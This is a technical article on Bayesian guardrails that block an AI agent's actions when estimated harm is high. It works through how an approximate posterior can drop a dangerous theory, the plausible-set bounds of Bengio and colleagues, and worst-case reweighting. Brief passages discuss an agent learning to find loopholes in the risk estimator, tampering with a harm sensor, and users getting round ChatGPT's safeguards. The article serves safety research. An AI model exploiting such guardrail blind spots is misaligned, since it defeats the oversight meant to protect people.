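# Conservative safety claims from Bayesian inference whose accuracy is not certified

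## Why an approximate posterior can make an unsafe action look safe

Bayesian inference revises degrees of belief in competing hypotheses as evidence arrives. Some researchers propose using it to make AI systems safer. In their designs, a Bayesian model of the world estimates the probability that an action proposed by an AI agent will cause harm. A *guardrail*, a check that runs before the action is taken, rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. But computers can rarely calculate the exact Bayesian answer. They produce an approximation whose accuracy usually nobody can prove, and if it underestimates the probability of harm, the guardrail can let a dangerous action through.

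The calculation starts from a set of theories. A *theory*, written τ, is one complete hypothesis about how the world produces observations, and it also assigns a probability of harm to every action. Its *prior*, P(τ), is the weight it carries before any data arrive. Its *likelihood*, P(D | τ), is the probability it assigns to the data D that did arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they sum to one:

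P(τ | D) = P(τ) P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) P(D | τ′)

The sum runs over every theory τ′ under consideration, and the result is the *posterior*. To get the action's average probability of harm, we multiply each theory's harm probability by that theory's posterior and add the products.

That average can mislead even when it is computed exactly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their harm estimates amounts to a vote, so if the member who is right is in the minority that expects harm, the average understates the danger.

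The denominator in Bayes' rule sums over all theories, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes the exact computation as typically intractable for any rich set of theories. Practitioners therefore compute an *approximate posterior*, q, in place of the exact P. Sampling methods, chiefly Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), take a random walk among the theories that, in the long run, visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Variational inference searches a convenient family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. Amortized inference trains a neural network in advance to estimate posterior probabilities quickly at run time.

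An approximate posterior can differ noticeably from the true one. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, point out that the true posterior lies outside the variational family in all relevant cases, which biases the result. For neural networks, researchers have occasionally used a very compute-intensive sampling run as a reference, and the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that approximations requiring less compute often differ substantially from it.

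### Three theories and one omission

A small example shows how such a difference can affect a safety check. Suppose three theories remain plausible after the data are in, and an agent proposes an action.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Average harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm probability of the action | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.6 | |
| Exact posterior P | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0087 |
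| Approximate posterior q | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0 | 0.0027 |

The exact average is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.0087. Theory 3 has 1% of the posterior weight but contributes more than two thirds of the average. If an algorithm misses theory 3, the other two weights rescale to 0.909 and 0.091, and the average falls to 0.0027. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.005 would block the action under the exact posterior but allow it under the approximate one.

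Nothing in the algorithm's output shows the omission. The weights sum to one, and the ratio between theories 1 and 2 is exactly right. A common check, the effective sample size, measures how uniform the ratio of posterior to approximation is across the samples the algorithm drew. Here that ratio is the same for both surviving theories, so the check returns a perfect score. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) gives a larger example, a sampler that scores 0.99 out of 1 on this measure while missing 87 percent of its target.

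Even the exact average of 0.0087 can be far below the true probability of harm, which is 0.6 if theory 3 is true. A safety claim needs a *harm bound*, a number meant to be at least as large as the true probability of harm. One such bound is the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives. If the algorithm never found theory 3, that bound would come out at 0.02 instead of 0.6.

### Measuring the gap between q and P

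Two measures of distance between probability distributions recur in this field. *Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences in weight:

TV(P, q) = ½ Σ |P(τ) − q(τ)|

The total variation distance between P and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. In the example it is half of 0.009 + 0.001 + 0.01, or 0.01. Xu's formula for missing mass, which adds up only the amounts by which q falls below P, gives the same number.

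Total variation is convenient for safety work because it limits the error in the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a harm probability. Someone who could prove that q lies within 0.01 of P could add 0.01 to the reported 0.0027 and correctly state that the exact average is at most 0.0127. The 0.01 would then be a *certified error bound*, meaning a proved upper limit on the inference error for the case at hand. The bound also has to be tight, because at a threshold of 0.005, a margin of 0.01 rejects every action, including perfectly harmless ones.

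The other measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(q ‖ P) = Σ q(τ) ln [q(τ) / P(τ)]

KL(q ‖ P) is the average, over theories drawn from q, of the logarithm of the factor by which q overweights them relative to P. It is not symmetric. In the example, KL(q ‖ P) is ln(1/0.99), about 0.01, which looks like an excellent fit, but KL(P ‖ q) is infinite because P gives some weight to a theory to which q gives none. Variational inference minimises KL(q ‖ P), the direction in which losing a theory has little effect. A small KL(q ‖ P) still limits the damage, because total variation is at most the square root of half the divergence (Pinsker's inequality). A proved divergence of 0.01 therefore guarantees a total variation of at most 0.07, a much looser bound than the true value of 0.01.

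*Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018), a paper on evaluating variational inference, illustrates the same point with continuous distributions. The posterior in its example has two separate peaks, one with 80 percent of the probability and the other with 20. A single bell curve fitted to this posterior covers only one of them. The ratio of posterior to approximation is constant wherever the curve places its samples, so the diagnostic the paper proposes does not detect the missing peak. The paper concludes that any divergence computed from the approximation's own samples is local in this way, but adds that starting the fit from several widely scattered points can reveal the second peak.

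The distance cannot simply be computed, because both formulas contain P, which the algorithm was meant to replace. Variational inference avoids this problem during optimisation by maximising a lower bound on ln P(D), the log probability of the data. The gap between the bound and ln P(D) is exactly KL(q ‖ P), but ln P(D) is unknown, so the optimiser's progress doesn't show how large the gap is. MCMC is guaranteed to converge eventually, but Matsui Smola (2026) proves in *MCMC Can See Can't See* that no finite checklist of diagnostics can certify that a given run has converged. According to *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (2010), deciding whether a chain has converged is computationally hard even for chains that converge fast. For amortized inference, Dalrymple and colleagues expect a larger or longer-trained network to approach the true posterior, and they suggest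 estimating the remaining error by sampling, but a certificate would need a proved limit on that error.

The error of an approximate posterior can sometimes be bounded. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2019) derives rigorous bounds for variational approximations that take fairly little computation, under a condition on how heavy the tails of the distributions are. These bounds apply to posterior means and measures of spread, so bounding the probability of a rare harm would require a further argument.

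### Inference error, misspecification and too little data

The difference between q and P is called *inference error* and comes from limited computation. A harm estimate can also be wrong when q equals P exactly, and both kinds of error can occur in the example.

Suppose the true theory is a fourth one that nobody wrote down, which is a case of *misspecification*. An exact computation over the other three still returns 0.0087, and more computing does not change it. The bounds that Bengio and colleagues prove depend on *realizability*, the assumption that the true theory is in the set and has positive prior probability. When realizability fails and the data are independent draws from one source, the posterior settles on whichever available theories are closest to the truth in KL divergence. This closeness concerns only the observed data, so a theory can predict ordinary observations very well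 and still be badly wrong about a rare harm.

Suppose instead that theory 3 is true and in the set, but its posterior is 0.01 because there is too little data to tell it from its rivals. The computation is exact and the set of theories is complete, yet the average is still 0.0087 against a true figure of 0.6. More observations help in this case. Bengio and colleagues show that, with independent draws, each observation raises the log of the ratio between the true theory's posterior and a rival's, on average by the KL divergence between the two theories. Theory 3's posterior is smaller than theory 1's by a factor of 90, or 4.5 in natural logarithms. If the average gain is 0.05 per observation, the two posteriors become equal after about 90 observations. An agent that acts before then relies on the low estimate.

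Haußmann and colleagues make nearly the same division for machine-learning models in physics, separating variability in training, finite data and misspecification. They warn that these do not separate cleanly in practice. They also add domain shift, where conditions in use differ from those in the training data. In the terms used here, a shift is a kind of misspecification if no theory accounts for it, and a shortage of data from the new conditions if the theories make different predictions about it.

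The three problems need different remedies. More computation reduces inference error, more observations help with thin data, and only a larger or better set of theories helps with misspecification. Even a certified error bound of zero would not add a missing true theory to the set.

### What counts as a guarantee

Most of these proposals fit the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, who use the term *guaranteed safe AI* for designs with three components. A *world model* describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable assurance that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the formal version, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (a rule for choosing actions from past observations) and a world model. The verifier computes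 or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. In a Bayesian guardrail, the posterior over theories serves as the world model, the definition of harm as the specification, and the threshold check as the verifier.

The definition allows several kinds of quantitative guarantee: a formal proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of violating the specification, or an estimate that merely converges on the right answer as computing resources grow. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and say that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. Ad hoc tests, standardised tests and automated searches for failures occupy levels 1 to 5. Probabilistic inference that would cover everything if it ran forever is level 6, and adding a deliberate search for the worst cases makes it level 7. Level 8 requires a formula for how much a finite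 run has left uncovered, level 9 a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 a proof short enough for people to check.

An uncertified posterior therefore reaches level 6 at best. Variational inference within a fixed family does not reach even level 6, because no amount of computation removes its bias. Convergence in the limit is also of little use in a guardrail that must decide now, because an algorithm that would eventually find theory 3 still outputs 0.0027 until it does.

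The same grading shaped a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to build a "gatekeeper" that checks an AI system's behaviour against a formal model. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), put amortized inference at level 6, or at level 8 with practical bounds for finite computation. The programme first aimed only at sound bounds, but after consultation it widened its scope to include estimates with eventual correctness, provided they incorporate adversarial training. In the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million into tools for formal modelling and verification.

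Both versions of the thesis, like the original framework, require a world model that can represent two kinds of uncertainty. *Bayesian* uncertainty assigns a probability to every possibility, while *Knightian* uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, covers a range of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, so the verifier has to check the specification against each one. To allow for Knightian uncertainty, the framework lets a world model return a set of probability distributions instead of just one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way because an accurate and interpretable probabilistic model of a person may be impossible to build.

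The example can also include a little Knightian uncertainty. Suppose an analyst distrusts the weight of 0.01 for theory 3 and will say only that the weight lies between 0 and 0.05, with the other two theories sharing the rest in their old ratio. The average harm probability then ranges from 0.0027 to about 0.033, and a cautious verifier uses 0.033. The calculation no longer depends on getting the weight of theory 3 right, but it still depends on 0.05 being a high enough upper bound and on someone having thought to include theory 3.

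Any such guarantee holds relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 37 percent. They reply to critics that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. The reply is fair, but making an assumption explicit does not show that it is true.

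A guarantee is a proof that, if the stated assumptions hold, the probability of harm does not exceed the stated bound. Some guarantees also state a chance that the bound itself fails. *Supporting evidence*, such as agreement between several runs, a diagnostic that finds nothing, or a team of testers failing to provoke bad behaviour, makes a safety claim more credible but does not rule out that it is false. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. Such evidence can still be more useful than a theorem whose assumptions nobody believes.

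For any conservative claim that rests on an approximate posterior, we therefore need to know what must be true for the claim to hold and whether anyone can check it. The ceiling of 0.0127 in the example holds if q lies within 0.01 of P, so a proof of that distance would establish the ceiling. Matsui Smola derives a bound on undetected sampling error whose condition is harder to check. The bound holds if the error belongs to a certain restricted class, and passing the diagnostics cannot establish that it does.

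## A guardrail that believes the most cautious plausible theory

A guardrail can use the highest harm probability that any member of the committee of wise people gives, instead of the committee's vote. That probability is at least as high as the right one. But a large set of theories usually includes some that predict disaster from any action. Bengio and colleagues (2025) therefore count a theory only while it keeps enough posterior weight. They prove that the highest harm probability among the remaining theories is a valid harm bound, both for independent observations and for data of any kind. Both proofs use the exact posterior P.

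### Independent observations

Let x stand for the current situation together with the action that the agent proposes. For each theory, the guardrail multiplies the posterior by the probability of harm that the theory gives for x. It then picks the *cautious theory*, written τ̃, which has the largest product:

τ̃ maximises P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ, D)

The harm bound is the probability of harm under τ̃, not multiplied by τ̃'s posterior probability. Proposition 3.3 of the paper assumes that the observations are independent draws from the true theory τ\*, which has positive prior probability, and that the theories form a finite or countable list, no two of which predict exactly the same observations. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, there is some number of observations N after which the bound never falls below the true probability of harm.

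The proof is short. Under these conditions the true theory eventually has a larger posterior than any rival. Write h(τ) for the harm probability under τ. From that point on,

P(τ\* | D) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ\* | D) h(τ\*)

The left inequality holds because τ\* has the largest posterior, and the right one because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ\* | D) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ\*).

In the three-theory example, the products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.006, so theory 3 is the cautious theory and the bound is 0.6. The approximate posterior q gives theory 3 no weight, so theory 2 has the largest product and the bound drops to 0.02.

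The proposition gives no value for N, so nobody can tell from it whether an agent has seen enough data. Before N, the rule can fail even with exact arithmetic. For example, if the posterior of theory 3 were below about 0.003, theory 3's product would be smaller than theory 2's, and the bound would be 0.02 even if theory 3 were true.

The condition that all theories predict different observations also matters. Suppose two theories agree about all of an agent's past and future observations and disagree only about an unrecorded harm. The first has a posterior of 0.95 and a harm probability of 0.02, and the second has a posterior of 0.05 and a harm probability of 0.3. The products are 0.019 and 0.015, so the rule uses the first theory's harm probability, 0.02. If the second theory is true, that estimate is too low, and no amount of data will correct it.

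### Data of any kind

An agent that learns while it acts influences what it sees next, so its observations are rarely independent draws from one source. The posterior may then not converge on the true theory, but Bengio and colleagues show that the true theory is unlikely ever to lose most of its weight.

The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. Each observation multiplies W by the probability that the posterior-weighted mixture of all theories gave to the observation, divided by the probability that the true theory gave to it. Suppose the true theory describes a fair coin and has a posterior of 0.25, while a rival with the remaining 0.75 predicts heads with probability 0.9. W starts at 4, and the mixture predicts heads with probability 0.8. If heads comes up, the true theory's posterior falls to about 0.16 and W rises to 6.4. If tails comes up, the posterior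 rises to 0.625 and W falls to 1.6. Because the coin is fair, the average of these two values of W is 4, the same as its starting value.

A *supermartingale* is a process that never rises on average, whatever has happened so far. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If a share had more than a 1 percent chance of ever growing a hundredfold, an investor could buy it, sell if it did, and expect a profit, which is impossible if the price never rises on average.

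Applied to W, this gives Proposition 4.2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory stays at or above δ times its prior at every time step:

P(τ\* | D) ≥ δ P(τ\*)

The argument also applies outside AI safety. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) uses the same martingale, the ratio of prior to posterior at the true parameter, to build statistical intervals that remain valid however often an analyst looks at the data.

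No one can improve the inequality much in general. Bengio and colleagues show this with two theories that disagree only about the first observation. The true theory gives some outcome a probability of δ, and its rival gives it probability 1. When that outcome occurs, the true theory's posterior drops to little more than δ times its prior, provided the prior was small. The theories agree about everything afterwards, so later observations don't change the posterior.

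### The plausible set

To turn this into a harm bound, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior, from τ₁ downwards, and keeps the theory at rank n if

P(τₙ | D) ≥ α [P(τ₁ | D) + … + P(τₙ | D)]

The theories that pass form the *plausible set*. The designer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller α admits more theories. The rule comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), in which an agent imitates a human demonstrator and considers only the models of the demonstrator in such a set.

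The sum in brackets never exceeds 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α passes. Proposition 4.2 keeps the true theory at or above δ P(τ\*). If α is smaller than that, the true theory is in the set, and the highest harm probability in the set cannot be lower than the true one. This is Proposition 4.5: if α < δ P(τ\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

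true probability of harm ≤ highest harm probability in the plausible set

The bound covers all actions at once, so it holds even for an agent that deliberately picks actions to get past the guardrail. It also no longer requires theories to predict different observations. In the example of the unrecorded harm, any α up to 0.05 keeps both theories and gives the correct bound of 0.3.

The choice of α decides the outcome in the three-theory example.

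| | α = 0.05 | α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible set under the exact posterior P | Theories 1 and 2 | Theories 1, 2 and 3 |
| Harm bound | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Plausible set under the approximate posterior q | Theories 1 and 2 | Theories 1 and 2 |
| Harm bound | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If the three theories each began with a prior of 1/3, α = 0.05 satisfies the condition only for δ above 0.15, so the guarantee may fail 15 percent of the time. With α = 0.005, the figure is 1.5 percent. The bound of 0.02, which comes from theory 2, is still high enough to block the action at a threshold of 0.005, but at a threshold of 0.05 the guardrail would let the action through. If the algorithm never found theory 3, no value of α would give a bound above 0.02.

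Proposition 4.3 gives a weaker bound that needs no plausible set. The bound is the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by δ P(τ\*). With equal priors and δ = 0.01, the example gives 0.006 / 0.0033, or 1.8, which is useless as a limit on a probability. Bengio and colleagues point out this defect and prefer the plausible set.

The condition on α depends on the prior of the true theory, which nobody knows. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below an estimate of that prior, and in a toy problem with about half a million models they use 10⁻¹⁴. They also describe a prior that treats theories as computer programs and halves the weight for every extra bit of length. A 20-bit theory then has a prior of about one in a million, so δ = 0.01 requires an α below about 10⁻⁸. A realistic description of the world would need far more than 20 bits, and at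 1,000 bits, or only 125 bytes, the prior is around 10⁻³⁰¹.

One way round this is to keep each theory whose posterior is at least δ times its own prior. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) derives this set from the same martingale. The set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − δ for any positive prior on the truth. A badly chosen prior makes the set larger but doesn't weaken the guarantee, as *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) explains for one family of models. But before any data arrive, the set contains every theory on the list, including those that predict disaster. The plausible set of Bengio and colleagues is always finite, but it requires them to guess P(τ\*).

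Keeping unlikely theories in the plausible set also offers some protection against tampering. Suppose a sensor records harm, and the agent could disable it. One theory predicts what harm will occur, and another predicts what the sensor will record. While the sensor works, both fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the plausible set contains both. Bengio and colleagues note that the guardrail can then block the first tampering attempt if tampering is also harmful under the theory about actual harm. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence against that theory.

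### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues test the rules on a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose payoffs it has to learn. Their bandit has 10 arms, each described by ten known binary features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that pay, and each reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all the theories have the same prior.

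Harm occurs when a single reward exceeds a fixed limit, which makes the bandit explode and ends the episode. The limit is roughly the average reward expected of the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The experimenters chose this to imitate conflicts between profit and safety. An arm whose average equals the limit causes an explosion on half of its pulls, while an arm whose average is 2 points lower does so on about 2 percent. The episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm. The agent favours arms with high expected reward but chooses with some randomness.

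The experiment compares four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. Each rejects an arm when its harm estimate exceeds a threshold C.

| Guardrail | Harm estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Harm probability under the true theory | Almost no explosions at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Posterior average | Average over the posterior | No explosions at small C, frequent ones at larger C; usually less reward than cheating |
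| Proposition 3.3 | Harm probability under the cautious theory | About as conservative as the plausible set with small α |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Highest harm probability in the plausible set | Rejects almost everything, even at larger C; few explosions and little reward |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Highest harm probability in the plausible set | Rarely rejects; frequent explosions |

Even with the guardrail that uses the true theory, many episodes end in an explosion at C = 0.1, because small risks add up. If every step carried a 0.1 chance of an explosion, 93 percent of 25-step episodes would end in one. The threshold for a single action must therefore be much lower than the acceptable risk for a whole episode.

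With a larger α, the guardrail lets the agent take more risks and collect more reward, up to a point. At C = 0.1, the highest values of α reduce the reward because the bandit explodes before the agent can collect much. At middling values, taking the worst case over the plausible set performs much like taking the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, sometimes the reverse. The worst-case rule therefore has no clear practical advantage in this problem. Its advantage is the theorem, which applies only at small α. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a guarantee that holds 99 percent of the time needs an α below about 0.00001, and above roughly 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing.

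A separate experiment measured how tight the bound was. The agent chose arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with both rejections and explosions switched off. The theory implies that the plausible set should overestimate the true harm at least 1 − 1,024α of the time. For larger α, the actual frequency was well above that minimum, but the overestimates came mostly from fairly safe arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually produced an underestimate. This is likely because such high-reward arms are rare, so a handful of leading theories will tend to predict that any given arm is more ordinary than it is. A harm bound can therefore have a high overall success rate and still fail on the actions it is meant to stop.

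None of these results involves inference error, because a computer can apply Bayes' rule to each of the 1,024 theories. Bengio describes the experiments in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* as toy settings that allow exact calculation. The tests show the drawbacks of small and large α when the posterior is correct, but not how a guardrail that uses q would perform.

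### How much smaller α must be

Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error among their open problems and ask how to correct for it conservatively. A short extension of their own argument shows what sort of accuracy would be enough. Suppose someone can prove that q never gives the true theory less than a certain fraction of its exact posterior:

q(τ\* | D) ≥ exp(−e) P(τ\* | D)

Here e measures the worst underweighting on a logarithmic scale, so e = 0.7 means that q at most halves the weight. Proposition 4.2 still applies to the exact posterior, since it describes what Bayes' rule would return and not what the computer did. Combining the two inequalities, q(τ\* | D) is at least exp(−e) δ P(τ\*) with probability at least 1 − δ. The weights in q sum to 1, so every theory to which q gives at least α enters the plausible set built from q. The true theory is therefore in that set,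 and the harm bound holds again, if

α < exp(−e) δ P(τ\*)

If q might underweight the true theory by some factor, α must shrink by the same factor. Errors in the weights of the other theories don't affect validity, although they can add needless caution. If the proof about q has a small chance of failing, that chance adds to δ.

Nobody knows which theory is true, so the proof has to cover every theory that might be. It also has to hold whenever the guardrail uses q. In the three-theory example, q gives theory 3 zero weight, so e is infinite and no positive α is small enough.

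A total variation guarantee is a much poorer fit. If TV(P, q) is at most η, then q could have taken all of η from the true theory, and all we know is that

q(τ\* | D) ≥ δ P(τ\*) − η

No α can work unless the right side is positive. For the 20-bit theory with δ = 0.01, this requires η below 10⁻⁸. The next table compares the requirements for that theory.

| What someone has proved about q | α must be below |
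|---|---|
| q equals P | 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| q gives the truth at least half its exact weight | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| q gives the truth at least a thousandth of its exact weight | 9.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Total variation distance at most 10⁻⁹ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total variation distance at most 0.01 | No value works |

An approximation that may be wrong by a factor of a thousand is thus usable, while one with a total variation error of 1 percent is not. An error of 1 percent would hardly change an average, but it can remove a single theory, which can move a maximum from 0.6 to 0.02. To get the necessary total variation bound from Pinsker's inequality, one would have to prove that the KL divergence is at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is about the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic.

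Some algorithms do control the ratio between q and P. In *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions with Infinity-Distance Guarantees*, Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2021) bound the largest absolute value of ln(q/P) over the whole space, which is at least as strong as the condition with exp(−e). They need this bound for differential privacy, a formal protection for people whose records are in a dataset, and they stress that bounds in total variation or KL divergence do not imply it. Their method converts samples with a total variation guarantee into samples with a ratio guarantee, but the initial error has to be exponentially small in the number of dimensions. The method also works only for log-concave distributions, which have a single peak, on a bounded convex region. A posterior over rival accounts of the world has separate peaks for separate accounts, so it is not log-concave.

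Even a guardrail that draws a million independent samples from the exact posterior has a 99 percent chance of missing a given theory whose weight is 10⁻⁸. It would need about 460 million samples for a 99 percent chance of drawing that theory at least once. A list of samples assigns zero weight to every theory it lacks, so the list can violate the ratio condition even when the distribution it was drawn from satisfies it.

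### Testing a theory is easier than finding it

There is a way to avoid relying on the weights in q altogether. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of a theory's posterior to its prior equals P(D | τ) / P(D). The set that compares each theory with its own prior therefore contains exactly the theories for which

P(D | τ) ≥ δ P(D)

Only P(D), the total probability of the data, requires a sum over all theories. Kirschner and colleagues replace it with the lower bound that variational inference maximises. This makes the test easier to pass, so the set can only grow, and it still contains the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. The lower bound is too small by a factor of exp(KL(q ‖ P)), so the set is the one that an exact calculation would give for a δ smaller by that factor.

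This works even for the approximation that lost theory 3. Its KL divergence from P is only about 0.01, so its estimate of P(D) is about 1 percent too low. With equal priors, theory 3 has a posterior-to-prior ratio of 0.03, so it easily passes the test at δ = 0.01 even though q gives it no weight. In the previous section, the low divergence failed to reveal the missing theory. That does no harm here, because the test uses the theory's own likelihood. Kirschner and colleagues also obtain valid sets from sampling, by scoring the predictions that the samples make before each observation arrives. Poor samples predict badly, so they produce a larger set.

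The computer must be able to evaluate the likelihood of each theory, and somebody has to propose theory 3 before the test can accept it. The harm bound is a maximum over the whole set, but a search that stops early returns the maximum over only the theories it found. That number can be too low but never too high, so any error makes actions look safer. Finding a dangerous theory that passes the test therefore shows that the bound is high, but finding none doesn't show that it is low.

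Bengio and colleagues call approximating the plausible set "much more difficult" than approximating the posterior. They list the search for a cautious theory as a separate open problem because the guardrail has to solve it at run time. The set can also be very large. Each theory that passes the rule raises the running total of posterior weight by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α), and the total cannot exceed 1. With α = 10⁻⁸ and a leading theory whose posterior weight is 0.9, the set can contain up to about 10 million theories. The theory that gives the highest harm probability also changes from one action to the next.

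For the search, Bengio and colleagues suggest amortized inference combined with sampling at a low or gradually falling temperature, which concentrates the samples on high-scoring theories. They also suggest amortized inference for the posterior, with MCMC as a supplement, and cite work on causal structures and language models as a sign that this is feasible. They expect a full theory of the evidence to be too large for these calculations. Bounds based on partial explanations might help, much as people reason cautiously about what could go wrong without modelling everything else. However, the likelihood test needs a probability for all the data, which a partial explanation may not supply.

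Bengio argues that, unlike most AI systems, this approach should become safer with more computing power. With unlimited computation, the estimates can converge on the exact posterior even if data is limited. This is a reasonable long-run hope, but using Proposition 4.5 with an approximate posterior today requires a bound on e.

The agent that proposes actions makes the problem worse. If the plausible set is exact, the agent's motives don't matter, because the bound covers every action. But if the set is approximate, an agent that tries many actions and keeps those the guardrail accepts will tend to collect the actions whose danger the search missed. Bengio and colleagues raise this possibility when they ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a later design from LawZero,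 a research organisation to which Bengio belongs, that uses a conservatively chosen threshold to allow for estimation error. For the opposite problem, excessive caution, Bengio and colleagues point to earlier work on pessimistic agents that learn from a mentor's harmless behaviour.

### When the true theory is not in the set

All of this assumes realizability. Without it, the posterior for independent data moves towards the available theories closest to the truth, but if several are equally close, it may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, one that gives heads a probability p above one half and one that gives it 1 − p. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between the theories by the same factor, so the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk. With p = 0.9 the factor is 9. After 100 tosses, a surplus of ten heads or ten tails is typical,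 which puts the odds at about 3.5 billion to one in favour of a false theory. With enough further tosses the odds will reverse, and they will keep reversing indefinitely. If an action is dangerous under only one of these theories, a guardrail with a moderate α will alternately block and allow it.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about this paper, argues that the harm bound depends on realizability, with no weaker guarantee if that assumption is even slightly wrong. It also argues that checking realizability would require checking that the system's world model is adequate wherever harm is possible, which restates the original safety problem.

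The second point seems right to us for open-ended settings. The first is slightly too strong, because the supermartingale argument still works if the set contains a suitable stand-in for the truth. Let τ′ be a theory in the set that gives at least as high a probability of harm as the truth does for the action in question, and whose likelihood for the data is at least exp(−b) times that of the truth. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, τ′ belongs to the plausible set whenever

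α < exp(−b) δ P(τ′)

This has the same form as the correction for inference error, with b in place of e. A wrong theory can therefore support a valid bound if it errs on the side of caution and predicts the data nearly as well as the true one.

However, b usually grows as data accumulate. Each independent observation raises b on average by the KL divergence between the truth and the stand-in. If that divergence is 0.01, b is about 10 after 1,000 observations, and α has to be about 22,000 times smaller than before. If another theory in the set fails to predict the danger but predicts ordinary observations almost perfectly, the stand-in's posterior does shrink at about this rate. Any fixed α then eventually excludes the stand-in, so the guardrail becomes less safe as it gets more data.

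## Taking the worst case in a neighbourhood of the computed posterior

A plausible set keeps some theories and discards the others. Another cautious approach keeps the whole computed posterior q but treats its weights as only roughly right. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, consider every distribution π within a chosen KL divergence of q, and use the highest average loss that any of them gives:

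worst case = highest average of L(τ) under π, over all π with KL(π ‖ q) ≤ C

L(τ) is the loss from an action if theory τ is true. In a guardrail, it would be the harm probability h(τ). C is the radius of the neighbourhood in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. A set of distributions around a reference distribution, used for taking the worst case, is called an *ambiguity set*. The neighbourhood here is an ambiguity set called a *KL ball*.

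Older robust Bayesian methods mostly vary the prior, but Watson and Holmes vary the computed posterior, which suits cases where that posterior is approximate. They list variational inference among the techniques that make such checks necessary.

If C is at least KL(P ‖ q), the ball contains the exact posterior P, so the worst case over the ball is at least as high as the exact average. This does not guarantee a bound on harm, because the exact average can itself be far too low. A KL ball can correct an average for inference error, but it cannot replace a maximum over a plausible set.

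### Exponential tilting

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but the worst one has a simple form. Pick a positive number λ, multiply each theory's weight by exp(λ L(τ)), and rescale:

π_λ(τ) = q(τ) exp(λ L(τ)) / Z_λ

Z_λ is the sum of the multiplied weights. This *exponential tilting* moves weight towards the theories with the highest losses, and a larger λ moves more of it. To see why no other distribution in the ball does worse, take any π and write out its divergence from the tilted distribution:

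KL(π ‖ π_λ) = KL(π ‖ q) − λ × (average of L under π) + ln Z_λ

The left side is never negative, and KL(π ‖ q) is at most C inside the ball. Rearranging gives

average of L under π ≤ (C + ln Z_λ) / λ

This inequality holds for every π in the ball and every positive λ. The two sides are equal when π is the tilted distribution π_λ and λ satisfies KL(π_λ ‖ q) = C. The tilted distribution is therefore the *least favourable distribution*, and we can find it by searching for λ instead of searching over all distributions. If C is so large that no λ satisfies this equation, the worst-case distribution puts all its weight on the theory with the highest loss.

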